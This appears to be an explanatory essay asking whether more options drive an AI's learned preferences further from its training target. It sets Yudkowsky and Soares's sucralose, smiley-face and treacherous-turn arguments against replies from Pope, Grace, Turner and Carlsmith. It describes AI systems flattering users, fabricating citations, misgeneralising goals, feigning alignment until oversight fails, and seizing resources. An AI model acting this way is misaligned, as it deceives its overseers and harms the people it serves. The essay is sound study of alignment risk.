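# Does a wider range of options drive an AI's preferences further from what it was trained for?

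## The claim and the terms needed to state it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect training to leave an AI system with wants that fit the training only roughly. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that the more the system can bring about, the further its choices will depart from what the training aimed at. They compare this to the human taste for sweetness, which people acquired when sweet things carried calories and which led them away from nourishment once they could make new foods. One such food is sucralose, an artificial sweetener that tastes much like sugar but gives the body almost no energy. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), by the economist Robin Hanson, paraphrases the book and lists sucralose, ice cream and sex with contraception as human likings that would have been very hard to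 predict.

### Sweetness without sugar

For most of human history, a liking for sweetness was useful because sweetness in the wild was a fairly reliable sign of calories. An anthropologist of taste explains in Sapiens that early humans struggled to get enough to eat, and that those who were better at finding calories tended to do better in general.

Chemists first broke that link in the nineteenth century with saccharin, the earliest artificial sweetener. Sucralose followed from an accident in 1976, which Klaus Roth and Erich Lück's *The Saccharin Saga* traces to a misheard word. Riaz Khan, a chemist at the sugar company Tate & Lyle, was studying how enzymes break down sugar molecules with added chlorine atoms, and he asked Leslie Hough's laboratory at the University of London for a sample. He told Hough's doctoral student Shashikant Phadnis that he wanted to "test" it. Phadnis heard "taste"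 and put a little on the tip of his tongue. That compound had four chlorine atoms and was about 200 times as sweet as table sugar. The systematic search that followed produced sucralose, which has three chlorine atoms and is about 600 times as sweet as table sugar.

Sucralose tastes sweet because it fits the receptor that detects sugar. Wang, Chen and colleagues imaged the receptor with sucralose attached and found the molecule in a cleft that closes around it (*Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor*, 2025). Most natural sweeteners bind in the same pocket, according to the review *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors* (2026). But the body doesn't digest sucralose as easily as sugar, because a chlorine atom at one position on the molecule hinders the enzymes that split sucrose, as Khan had already shown. In a study that Roth and Lück cite, people who swallowed a single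 labelled dose excreted 85.5% of it in faeces and 11% in urine within five days.

The figure of 600 refers to weight, so a manufacturer needs far less sucralose than sugar for the same taste. In *A Comparison of Psychophysical Dose-Response Behaviour across 16 Sweeteners*, Wee, Tan and Forde (2018) had 40 volunteers rate sweetness on a scale from 0 to 100. At the highest concentrations tested, sucralose reached 35 and sucrose (table sugar) 33. Sucralose therefore tastes barely sweeter than concentrated sugar, and differs from it mainly in lacking the calories. A candy bar, by contrast, has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food in the ancestral environment. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, gives it as an example of a superstimulus, a thing that triggers a drive more strongly than anything in the conditions that formed the drive.

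Many people buy sucralose because it has no calories, and Wee and colleagues connect its growing use with demand for lower-calorie food. For those buyers, it serves a deliberate aim as well as a taste. Sucralose is still good evidence about what can satisfy the taste for sweetness, but it is much weaker evidence about how far that taste governs what people eat.

### Drives, proxies and targets

A *drive* is a learned or evolved tendency to favour things with certain features, regardless of what those features once indicated. The human taste for sweetness is an example. When applied to a machine, the word means only a consistent bias in its behaviour and doesn't imply feeling. A *proxy* is a feature that correlated with the target during training and that a drive responds to instead of the target, as the human drive responds to sweetness instead of nourishment. Most agents have many drives,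 and an agent's *learned preference* is the ranking of options that its drives produce together.

The *training target* is either what the training process selects for or what the trainer intends, and the two can differ. Evolution has no trainer, so in the human case the target can only be what natural selection favours, which is reproduction, and nourishment contributes to that. A company that trains a chatbot does have intentions. Suppose it rewards answers that users approve of, hoping to get answers that help them, and suppose users approve of flattery. A drive to flatter then fits what the process selects for and departs only from what the company intended. Yudkowsky and Soares give this case in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of their book's online supplement, where they point out that the training data fit equally well with a goal of being helpful and a goal of making people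 call the answer helpful.

### How training shapes a machine's preferences

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a huge collection of numbers called weights, which determine what text it produces. The weights start out more or less random. Soares and his interviewer Spencer Greenberg go through the main stages of training in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025).

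In the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. After a huge number of these steps, the model predicts text well but does not yet behave like an assistant. So people write examples of good answers, and the same procedure makes similar answers more probable. The model also produces pairs of answers for people to compare. Engineers use the comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, then train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Newer systems have an additional stage in which the model writes long chains of reasoning on problems such as mathematical puzzles, and training reinforces the chains that reach the correct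 solution. Developers usually add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, which does not change the weights.

At each of these stages, the procedure scores outputs and strengthens whatever inside the model helped to produce the high-scoring ones. Nobody writes a preference into the model. Two sets of drives that would produce the same outputs throughout training earn the same score, so the scoring doesn't favour either. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than...*, another page of the supplement, with an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may favour smooth, regular arm movements, approving looks from the owner, bright colours, or (most likely, they think) some mixture of many such things. All of these get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour where the AI could get approval or bright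 colours without a barn.

Soares suspects that something like this explains why chatbots have invented court cases when asked for a legal brief. Training on text prediction rewards output that resembles what a real lawyer would write, and a brief with made-up citations resembles a real brief more closely than "I don't know" does. On his account, a tendency from this first stage of training overpowers the later training to follow instructions. He presents this as his best guess, since no one can yet determine a model's drives from its weights. Even if he is right, the example doesn't show how far a typical drive ends up from its target.

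### Options, and three quantities that can move separately

An agent's *option set* is everything it could bring about, given its abilities and surroundings. Its *favourite option* is the one in that set that ranks highest under its learned preference. Sucralose was in nobody's option set in 1900, although human taste receptors would have responded to it then as they do now. Greater ability enlarges the set, because a capable agent can make things that it could never have found. Soares thinks the human departure from evolution's target became obvious only when people grew clever enough "to make more options for themselves". The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer expects a superintelligent AI to have options that humans "could not have dreamed of".

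The central claim, from Yudkowsky and Soares, is that an AI's desires diverge from its training target "in the presence of more intelligence and more technological options". "Diverge" could mean several things here.

The distance between an AI's preferences and what it was trained for could mean the disagreement between the agent's learned ranking and the ranking that the training target implies. We could measure this by counting the pairs, out of all things that could ever exist, that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The count does not depend on what the agent is able to do, so it can stay fixed while technology advances.

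It could refer to the *shortfall*, which is the target's score for the best available option minus its score for the option the agent chooses. Write $U$ for the learned preference, $V$ for the target and $S$ for the option set. Then, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{shortfall}(S) = \max_{x \in S} V(x) - V(x^*), \qquad \text{where } x^* \text{ is the option in } S \text{ that maximises } U.$$

The shortfall is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no available option would have served the target better than the one chosen. The $U$ scores only determine the choice, so only their order matters, whereas the shortfall depends on the sizes of the $V$ scores. The formula also assumes that the agent takes its favourite option, which is disputed.

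Or it could refer simply to the target's score for what the agent chooses, $V(x^*)$, with no comparison to what else was on offer.

A small menu shows how the three differ. Suppose an agent short of energy has a drive for sweetness, and its target is nourishment. Each option has an invented score for the drive, then one for the target: berries (6, 6), roots (3, 4), a sucralose drink (9, 0) and a better fruit (8, 8).

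| Option set | Agent picks | Target's score for the pick | Best target score available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berries, roots | Berries | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Berries, roots, sucralose drink | Sucralose drink | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Berries, roots, better fruit | Better fruit | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| All four | Sucralose drink | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With only berries and roots to choose from, the two rankings agree, so an observer could not tell whether the agent cared about sweetness or nourishment. Soares makes the same point about present-day AI, where we would expect good behaviour under training conditions whether the system has the intended drives or strange ones that happen to overlap with them. Across all four foods, the rankings disagree about three of the six pairs, all of which include the drink, and they already disagreed about those pairs before anyone made it.

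The shortfall can also rise without the target's score falling. Between the second and fourth rows, it rises from 6 to 8 because the best available option scores higher, although the agent consumes the same drink and still gets no nourishment. The shortfall can even rise while the agent does better by the target. If the options added to berries and roots are instead honey (7, 7) and a hardy grain (5, 12), the agent switches from berries to honey. The target's score rises from 6 to 7, but the shortfall rises from 0 to 5 because the grain would have scored 12. A larger shortfall is therefore compatible with a better outcome. The catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares predict requires the target's score for what the AI chooses to collapse, where the target is what people intended.

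For any menu, adding options never lowers the best available target score or the drive's score for the agent's choice, because each is a maximum over a larger set. The target's score for the agent's choice can rise or fall. A new option can even eliminate the shortfall: if a nourishing syrup (10, 8) is added to the four foods, the agent switches to it and the shortfall drops from 8 back to 0.

So the claim that power widens the gap needs a premise about which options power adds. Roughly, the new options that rank highest by the agent's drives must tend to rank low by the target. Adding many options like the better fruit would not widen the gap, but adding a single sucralose drink would be enough to widen it if the agent always takes its favourite.

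The formula also assumes that the learned preference $U$ stays fixed as the option set grows, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on. They describe an AI's good behaviour as a balance among many internal forces, and that balance could shift once the AI is smarter or has more control over its own inputs. $U$ itself would then change, and a gap could open even without new options.

There are three main positions on the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that drives learned from a limited range of options will be best satisfied by things the trainer never considered, and that a superintelligence could make those things. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replies in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that learned drives can stay close to their target. He argues that training exposes AI systems directly to human values, whereas ancestral humans had no concept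 of reproductive fitness for evolution to attach rewards to. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, grants that an AI's drives may well be strange, but argues that safety depends mainly on whether it is motivated to reject dangerous actions, whatever outcome it would most prefer.

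## The case that more options widen the gap

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the new options an AI likes best will tend to rank low by its target, and they give their reasons piecemeal across the book's supplement. In its strongest form, their argument has five premises:

1. Training keeps whatever produces good behaviour soonest, so shallow drives form before the learner understands what they are for.
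2. The training data fit several targets equally well.
3. Greater intelligence gives an AI more options, and the means to invent still more, until nearly every choice it faces is unlike those in its training.
4. The best solution to a problem, by whatever measure, tends to lie at an extreme.
5. What the trainer wanted is rarely the most efficient way to satisfy a drive that is not about it.

If all five premises hold, an AI that can do more will tend to choose things further from what people intended. Premises 1 and 2 show only that some mismatch exists. They could be just as true of an AI that never did anything new, and that AI's mismatch might never harm anyone. The claim that the gap widens depends on premise 3, the only one in which anything increases with ability. Premises 4 and 5 imply that the AI will choose from the most extreme options in its larger set, and that these will rarely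 be what its trainers wanted.

### How a drive comes to miss its target

Squirrels hoard nuts, probably without any idea that the nuts will feed them later. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, ancestral squirrels with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived the winter a little more often, and over time the instinct became a compulsion. To store nuts as part of a plan to survive until spring and mate, a squirrel would need a brain that understood winter, eating and mating and how they connect. Its ancestors had to get through the winter long before any such brain existed.

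Instinct is a rough substitute for planning. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a few studies in which squirrels left 70% or more of their hidden nuts unrecovered. They also mention studies in which beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water, ignored visible leaks that experimenters had silenced. They argue that human taste has a similar history, because natural selection could more easily attach an existing reward to the taste of sugar than to a concept of nutrition, which our ancestors' brains lacked.

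Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to favour the easiest mechanism, much as evolution did in animals. If engineers could design a helpful system deliberately, it might praise people when praise would do them good. Today's chatbots seem instead to have picked up a basic impulse to flatter, which harms users at risk of psychosis. Yudkowsky and Soares think it fairly likely that a superintelligence would pass through a stage with many shallow drives like this one and keep a mixture of badly aimed goals from it. This guess relies on the analogy with animals, which is weakest on the order of events, since Carlsmith notes that language models must learn what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean very early in their development.

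Premise 2 would hold even if the guess were wrong. An AI that had no squirrel-like instincts and planned coherently towards long-term goals would still have learned those goals from data that fit both helping people and being called helpful.

### What happens when the options multiply

Today's AI systems behave strangely mostly in strange situations. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly be in such situations. It would have options that no human or AI had ever had, and the technology to create more, so "practically every choice becomes extreme". They compare this to a modern diet, since almost everything we can eat today, including ice cream, is extreme compared with what our ancestors could find.

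Suppose an AI always behaves well in familiar situations and always badly in radically new ones. It will behave badly 0.1% of the time if one situation in a thousand is new, and 90% of the time if nine in ten are. So an AI could have a low failure rate today and a very high one later without any change in its drives.

Premise 4 concerns which of the new options the AI would pick. Yudkowsky and Soares support it with a footnote on linear programming, a branch of optimisation theory, but Carlsmith considers the footnote insufficient. A fuller account is in *Edge instantiation*, a page on Arbital, the website where Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking on AI alignment in the 2010s. The page's main example is Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile and teach them this goal with pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI with this goal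 would fill all the space it could reach with microscopic smiley faces.

The faces are microscopic because the goal depends on the number of smiles and not on their size. With a fixed amount of matter $M$, and an amount $m$ in each face, the AI can make $M/m$ faces, so it makes the most faces when $m$ is as small as possible. An AI that picked at random from everything that counts as a smile would sometimes choose something odd, but an AI that maximises the count usually will, because it pushes any feature the goal leaves out to whatever extreme raises the count. An AI too weak to build faces out of molecules can't vary $m$, so the same goal leads it to please people instead.

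Patching the goal may not help. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the building because more water scores higher under its goal. If its makers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other machines to do the carrying. If they change the goal so that four buckets of water fully meet it, the AI may still send for more machines to keep refilling the cauldron, because that raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

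Finally, they might design it to accept any plan that scores at least 0.999. Flooding the building also passes that test, and an earlier step in the AI's reasoning could produce the flooding plan because it scored well on something else, such as saving disk space. This case is relevant to the assumption that an agent always takes its favourite option. Yudkowsky argues that strong selection at any one stage would be enough to produce an extreme result. But the example shows only that such an agent could flood the building, and how often it would do so depends on what the earlier steps select for.

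Premise 5 is about what people lose when the AI gets more of what it wants. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that cares about symmetry. If it could rearrange matter, it could make something more symmetrical out of the atoms in a human body, or turn the material of our civilisation into factories for symmetrical objects. So it might not keep people around just because human bodies have matching left and right sides and people make symmetrical things like car wheels.

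Suppose the AI values a peculiar kind of symmetry that humans have to a very high degree. The people alive today still aren't the most symmetrical people possible, so the AI could repeatedly clone the most symmetrical one, or engineer better ones. It would also have no reason to let them live freely, since keeping them in compact storage that needs few resources would leave more for making others. Each of these steps would give the AI more symmetry and take away something people care about, but the AI could take them only if it had the necessary abilities. An AI that couldn't rearrange matter, clone people or confine them would have to leave them roughly as they were.

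Farming shows a similar progression with abilities that humans already have. Farmers keep hens because nobody has a more efficient way to make eggs. Factory farm managers cared mainly about the number of eggs, so they kept the birds in very unpleasant conditions because that was cheapest. Breeders produced hens that lay faster, and meat chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk. Several startups are now trying to make beef without cattle, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect there would be far fewer cows if they succeed.

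Some people press farms to treat hens better because they care about hens, which is a separate preference from wanting cheap eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could also have other preferences that made it treat people well, but they insist that those preferences would have to be about people. For this reason they reject the view of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, that an AI which loved simplicity would love humans for being good at simplifying. They also reject the plan of Elon Musk's company xAI to make its AI care above all about truth and curiosity. Humans produce some truths, but an AI that wanted as many as possible would find more efficient sources.

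So premise 5 applies only to drives that are not about people. This makes the first two premises more important than they look, because they lead to catastrophe only if training both leaves some mismatch and fails to produce any drive that is about people in the right way and strong enough to count.

### From video games to the sharp left turn

Yudkowsky had the core of the argument by 2007. His post *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* opens with online games, which at least three people had died playing after days without rest. He wondered how a product could become so involving that someone who had used it for 57 hours would choose another hour over food or sleep, and his explanation was competition between sellers. A company whose game is 5% more addictive than a rival's might take half of the rival's customers, so companies keep looking for stronger stimuli, far beyond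 anything in the ancestral environment. Players don't have to become any cleverer to encounter these stimuli because the companies do the searching, but a superintelligence would itself search for stimuli that satisfy its drives.

Arbital's *Context disaster* applies the idea to AI with a deliberately simplified story. Programmers who want an AI to make people happy train it to produce smiles. At first it can get smiles only by doing its work well. Later it controls some simple robots and learns that tickling people makes them smile, so the programmers change its goals to rule that out. Once it understands people better, it realises that heroin would produce far more of what it counts as happiness. It remembers that the programmers changed its goals after the tickling, so it behaves reassuringly and waits. Eventually it turns every galaxy it can reach into tiny computers that run the simplest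 thing its goals count as happiness.

Two different failures occur in this story, and Yudkowsky separates them with a few inequalities. Let $V$ be what people value, scaled so that never running the AI scores 0, and let $U$ be the AI's own preference. Let $\pi_1$ be the plan that does best by $U$ while the AI has few options, and $\pi_2$ the plan that does best by $U$ once it has many. Yudkowsky calls the first failure "more options, more problems". In simplified notation, it occurs when

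$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{people}}[V \mid \pi_1] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[V \mid \pi_1] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{AI, later}}[V \mid \pi_2] < 0.$$

The programmers and the AI both expect the early plan to do good, so the AI isn't deceiving anyone. Later, with more options, it follows a plan that it expects to leave people worse off than if they had never run the AI. In the second failure, a *treacherous turn*, the middle inequality is reversed. The AI already expects its course to end badly for people, and hides this until they can no longer stop it. In both cases, the target's score for what the AI chooses falls below zero, which is much worse than a growing shortfall. The inequalities define these failures precisely, but they don't show that either is likely.

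The philosopher John Danaher objected that developers could test an AI in a constrained setting before releasing it. Yudkowsky compares such tests to drawing balls from a barrel. The draws support statistical conclusions about that barrel, but not about a different one, such as a powerful AI with new options. He concedes that the lack of a logical guarantee proves little, since nobody can logically guarantee that electrons will have the same mass next year, yet we are right to expect it. We need a specific reason to expect the AI to behave differently after testing, and he thinks the wider range of options is one. The wider range also undermines fixes made during development, because programmers who remove every bad extreme they can see in a narrow set of options will tend to miss the ones that appear in a wider set.

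Testing is even less informative if the AI might be pretending. In an exchange reproduced in *Context disaster*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who is due to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal where a con man could steal ten billion instead. Asking this person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday reveals nothing, because an altruist and a con man would both hand them over. Danaher worried that, on this reasoning, no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky agrees that short-term behaviour can't rule one out, but thinks developers could get evidence in other ways, such as recording an AI's thoughts to catch its first intention to hide them. Carlsmith objects that people who treat AI misbehaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also learn from the cases in which AI behaves well.

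In a 2022 post on what he called the *sharp left turn*, Soares added a claim about timing. He expected that at some point an AI's abilities would carry over to many new fields at once, but that the good behaviour instilled in training would not. His main analogy was human evolution, in which general intelligence let people master one field after another without making them care about reproductive fitness. If the gap widened slowly, developers might notice and correct it, but a sudden jump in ability could give the AI many new options before anyone had seen how it behaved with a few more. The claim that more options widen the gap doesn't require a jump, but a jump would make the gap much harder to close.

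The argument also differs from Yudkowsky's older thesis that human value is fragile, which holds that an AI could get almost every human value right, miss one, and still ruin the future. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also in the supplement, illustrates this with an AI that shares all our values except a liking for novelty, and so finds the best possible day and repeats it forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this to happen, because engineers skilled enough to get so close could almost certainly stop the AI from acting before they had finished.

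In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky similarly says that the book puts little emphasis on the older thesis because current technology is too poor to come that close to human values. He expects training to get some terms of an AI's preferences "sorta right on the training distribution", but with maxima outside it that are far from where people hoped. The human liking for sweetness is one such term, with sucralose as its distant maximum. An AI that lacked only one human value could be fixed by adding it. An AI with terms like these could have something corresponding to every human value and still go wrong on each of them, once it had the means to reach those distant maxima.

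### Whether caring a little would be enough

A superintelligence with the resources of many galaxies could give people wonderful lives while giving up almost nothing else it wants, so perhaps it would need to care about us only a little. We can write this hope as $U = W + \varepsilon V$, where $V$ is what people value, $\varepsilon$ is a very small weight and $W$ is everything else the AI wants. When extra resources no longer added much to $W$, the AI would spend some of what remained on $V$. More power could then be good for people, since even a billionth of the universe is far more than humanity has now.

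Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's preferences would have this form. They say that partly instilling human-like values in an AI is different from instilling them fully but at a low weight. They also don't accept that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time must be 95% nice, since it could have many different reasons for acting that way. And they doubt that AI systems would come to care about every idea they met in training. They suspect that humans' apparent tendency to pick up all sorts of concerns from their surroundings is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past.

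Even if an AI picked up a small preference for "free people getting what they want", they expect its other preferences to distort it. They compare this to people who want to preserve nature. Given the power, many of these people would get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that cause agony, because they also care about suffering. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to edit us first, to suit preferences that we don't share. This means that what the AI values about people depends on everything else it values, so $W$ and $V$ are not separate terms in the formula.

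The phrase "free people getting what they want" can also mean many things. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI that grants any wish within a small budget, until someone wishes for the end of humanity. Another AI holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. A third counts nearly all living things equally as people, so it builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. A fourth copies human minds into a simulation to save matter and leaves them alone, and the first people to master the simulation become its permanent dictators.

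Yudkowsky and Soares say these are illustrations, not predictions. The list shows that caring about people is a much less definite aim than it sounds, but not how likely each version is. Some versions are also far better than extinction, which is the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares expect. In one of them, we get a small habitable world where the AI satisfies all our apparent preferences, including spiteful ones. Many people would choose that over extinction.

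They think humanity could one day build an AI that cares in the right way. Nobody would have to list every human value and give each a weight, because an AI could in principle have the goal of doing what people mean, including what they would mean if they were wiser and knew more. They object to trying this in a hurry with current training methods, which they consider far too imprecise for so narrow a target.

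## The case that learned drives stay close to their target

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that the target is so narrow. Two people who reflected on their values for as long as they liked would probably still disagree, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore cover a region. An AI whose values fell inside it would leave you no worse off, on average, than if other people's values decided the long-run future. A larger region around it contains values that incentives can keep in check. For instance, particularly cruel people mostly behave acceptably because it is in their interest.

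Grace concedes that the region of values that incentives can make safe is probably smaller for more capable creatures. Incentives restrain an agent only while its alternatives are worse, and an AI that gains options may have better alternatives. But more power wouldn't by itself push an AI's values out of the human region.

### How much a small error costs

If some error is harmless, we need to know how much error training leaves. Grace uses $d$ for the distance between the values people try to teach an AI and the values it learns. She sees two things that could make $d$ large. Training on a finite number of examples always leaves some error. Training might also produce an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to share its trainers' values, in which case its real values could be almost anything. If developers can avoid creating such an AI, she thinks $d$ is plausibly very small,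 and more data would make it smaller. People may learn many of their values from examples too, so an AI's errors could be about as large as the differences between people.

Grace's evidence is how well AI has learned other complicated things. The website This Person Does Not Exist shows realistic portraits of people made up by a neural network. Grace displays eight of them without picking the best, and says almost none of the site's faces have anything blatantly wrong with them, although she once saw one made of neon green goo.

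Grace uses the faces to answer Yudkowsky's older thesis that human value is fragile. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, and a person listing human values from memory might leave out the dislike of boredom. A system trained on a great many examples doesn't make that kind of mistake. She can't think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and asks whether disaster is supposed to follow if an AI values satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy.

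A small calculation shows when she would be right. Suppose people want joy and satisfaction equally and consider a life without either one worthless. An AI has resources $R$ to divide between them, spending $a$ on joy and $b$ on satisfaction. Let the target be $V = \sqrt{ab}$, and let the AI have learned slightly wrong weights, $U = a^{0.6}b^{0.4}$. It will spend 60% of its resources on joy and 40% on satisfaction, so that

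$$V = \sqrt{0.6R \times 0.4R} \approx 0.49R,$$

whereas an equal split would have given $0.5R$. People get 98% of the best possible result however powerful the AI becomes. The shortfall does grow, from about 1 when $R$ is 100 to about 10,000 when $R$ is a million, but the target's score rises from 49 to about 490,000.

If the AI gives satisfaction no weight, it devotes no resources to it, and $V$ falls to zero. This omission corresponds to the missing nose, and Grace is right that training on many examples seldom produces such omissions.

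A third kind of error is harder to rule out. Suppose the AI's weights are exactly right, but its drive for joy responds equally to a counterfeit that takes a tenth of the resources to produce. Before anyone can make the counterfeit, the AI's choices are perfect. Afterwards it puts all the resources it had set aside for joy into the counterfeit, so $a$ and $V$ are both zero. More data about joy as people have known it would not reveal the problem, because the AI's drive and the intended one agree on all of that data. So $d$ can be tiny over the options people have had so far and enormous over the ones a more capable AI could create. The failure Yudkowsky now expects is much more like this one than like a missing value.

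Making a typical face is a different task from finding the most face-like image possible, so the generated faces don't show which kind of error is more likely. The network that makes them, the generator, turns random numbers into images. It is trained alongside a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real photographs. After training, the generator produces typical faces. If someone instead searched all possible images for the one the discriminator rated highest, the result might look nothing like a face, because nearly all possible images are unlike anything the discriminator has learned to judge. An AI that searches for the plan with the highest score by its learned values is doing the same kind of search.

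Carlsmith makes a similar distinction with cats. He suspects that an AI needs a less accurate concept of a cat to recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs than to make the most cat-like image possible. He finds it unclear how to test the second ability. When he asks current image models for a maximally cat-like picture, they produce quite reasonable cats. But he leans towards searching for the image that a network is most confident is a cat, because asking for that image may not produce it, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them.

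An AI could also plan the way a generator makes faces, by producing plans like those people have made and choosing a good one. That would keep it near familiar options, where its values fit well. But some things people want from a very capable AI, such as a cure no one has come close to finding, may need a plan unlike any that people have made. Grace's evidence is therefore much more reassuring about an AI that mostly imitates than about one that searches widely for whatever scores highest.

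### How people come to want ice cream

Yudkowsky cited ice cream as something evolution never built us to want. Pope replies that our liking for it is easy to explain if we trace step by step how the drive formed.

Natural selection favoured brains with circuits that reward eating foods rich in sugar, fat and salt, though the reward also depends on things like how full the person is. A child has to learn to want ice cream, because the circuits don't contain that desire. When the child tries some, the circuits fire and reinforce whatever led to eating it, and after a few repetitions the child seeks it out. Food companies then find it profitable to make products that trigger the circuits strongly, since people will pay for more.

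Pope argues that a person becomes more inclined to seek ice cream only if they eat it and their brain rewards them for it. His advice to AI developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", though he admits that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

Pope also thinks that comparisons between evolution and AI training match up the wrong things. The genome sets up the brain's learning process and reward circuits, so it corresponds to an AI's training code. What a person learns is mostly stored in the connections between brain cells, which correspond to an AI's weights. Evolution changes the genome and can't directly adjust what anyone learns, whereas gradient descent changes the weights directly.

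On this account, people who hunted gazelles and people who buy ice cream are the products of two different training runs, the first with rewards for eating gazelle and the second with rewards for eating ice cream, rather than one trained system meeting new situations. Pope expects two systems trained on different data to differ more than a single system does in two settings, so he thinks the comparison with evolution makes AI look less predictable than it is.

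The mathematics of one kind of training fits his account. In REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning, an agent in situation $s$ takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$. Its weights $\theta$ then change by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes that action and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The term after $r$ is the direction in which the weights must move to make the action more probable. The reward only scales the step, and an action that the agent never tries produces no step of its own. But all actions share the same weights, so rewarding one can also make similar ones more probable.

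Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues on similar grounds that agents trained in this way won't mainly come to value reward. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimizer if it reliably makes choices such as taking reward without pizza over pizza without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza during training might well prefer the pizza. In 2023 Turner added a note that the post is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour without having it predict the results of its actions. These methods include REINFORCE and PPO. Developers have often used PPO to train chatbots.

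Other methods are less reassuring. The writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. An agent that can predict rewards may search for the plan with the highest predicted reward, even if it has never tried that plan. People do something similar. Someone can want to try a drug after reading about it, and the chemists who looked for better sweeteners after the 1976 accident were pursuing tastes that nobody had experienced.

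A drive can also miss its target when trainers reward only what they want. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, but always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. The researchers had rewarded the AI only for collecting the coin, but during training it could earn that reward just by running to the end.

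Pope accepts that such failures happen, and says that misleading correlations in training data are one way for bad behaviour to arise. But he argues that ice cream isn't an example, because people do receive a reward for eating it. If he is right, one of Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite illustrations is poor evidence that an AI's drives will stray from what its trainers want, though that doesn't show that the drives will stay close.

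The advice not to reward bad actions also requires trainers to recognise them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, say that reward functions are rarely perfect because they mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. Suppose a trainer rewards an AI for making her money, because money usually helps her do what she cares about. The AI may learn to value money for its own sake. Nobody would notice as long as making money also helped her, but with new options it could stop helping. For example, the AI might find a way to make her rich that left her unable to spend the money.

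This suggests that Pope's account still leaves a gap, but between the reward and its intended target rather than between the drives and the reward. A person's liking for ice cream fits the brain's reward, but that reward departs from what evolution selected for. An AI's drives could likewise fit the trainer's reward function very closely while that function gives high scores to things the trainer would hate. For each new option that the function misjudges, the trainer must either foresee the error or notice it when the AI first takes that option.

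Trainers have advantages that evolution lacked. They can look at what an AI did, change the reward the same day and continue training the same system. They can also keep its weights fixed after release, so that it can't develop a lasting preference for something new just by trying it. But catching bad options as they appear only works if people can see the problem and survive its first occurrence.

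Pope also thinks that how well developers can instil a tendency roughly depends on how much data they have that demonstrates it. He was answering Yudkowsky's challenge to have an AI make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to its cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope replied that there are no examples of people copying strawberries, but plenty of people following instructions, doing research and acting on human values. He would train an AI on examples of those and have people supervise it as it worked towards the strawberry in many small steps. This is a sensible way to approach one unprecedented task. It also means an AI's good conduct with unprecedented options would have to come from general tendencies learned on ordinary ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that those tendencies would carry over.

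### Whether the argument would condemn people too

If slightly wrong values ruin the future whenever a powerful enough agent acts on them, then slight differences between people's values should do the same. Carlsmith raises this point in an appendix on the fragility of value. The closest thing he has found to a formal argument for fragility is an appeal to *extremal Goodhart*, in which a proxy that tracks its target over ordinary options stops doing so among extreme ones. Two rankings may agree well over a limited set of options but diverge over the far larger set that a powerful agent searches. The top option in one ranking could then be no better, by the other, than an option picked at random, and a random arrangement of the matter in the universe would be worth almost nothing to anyone.

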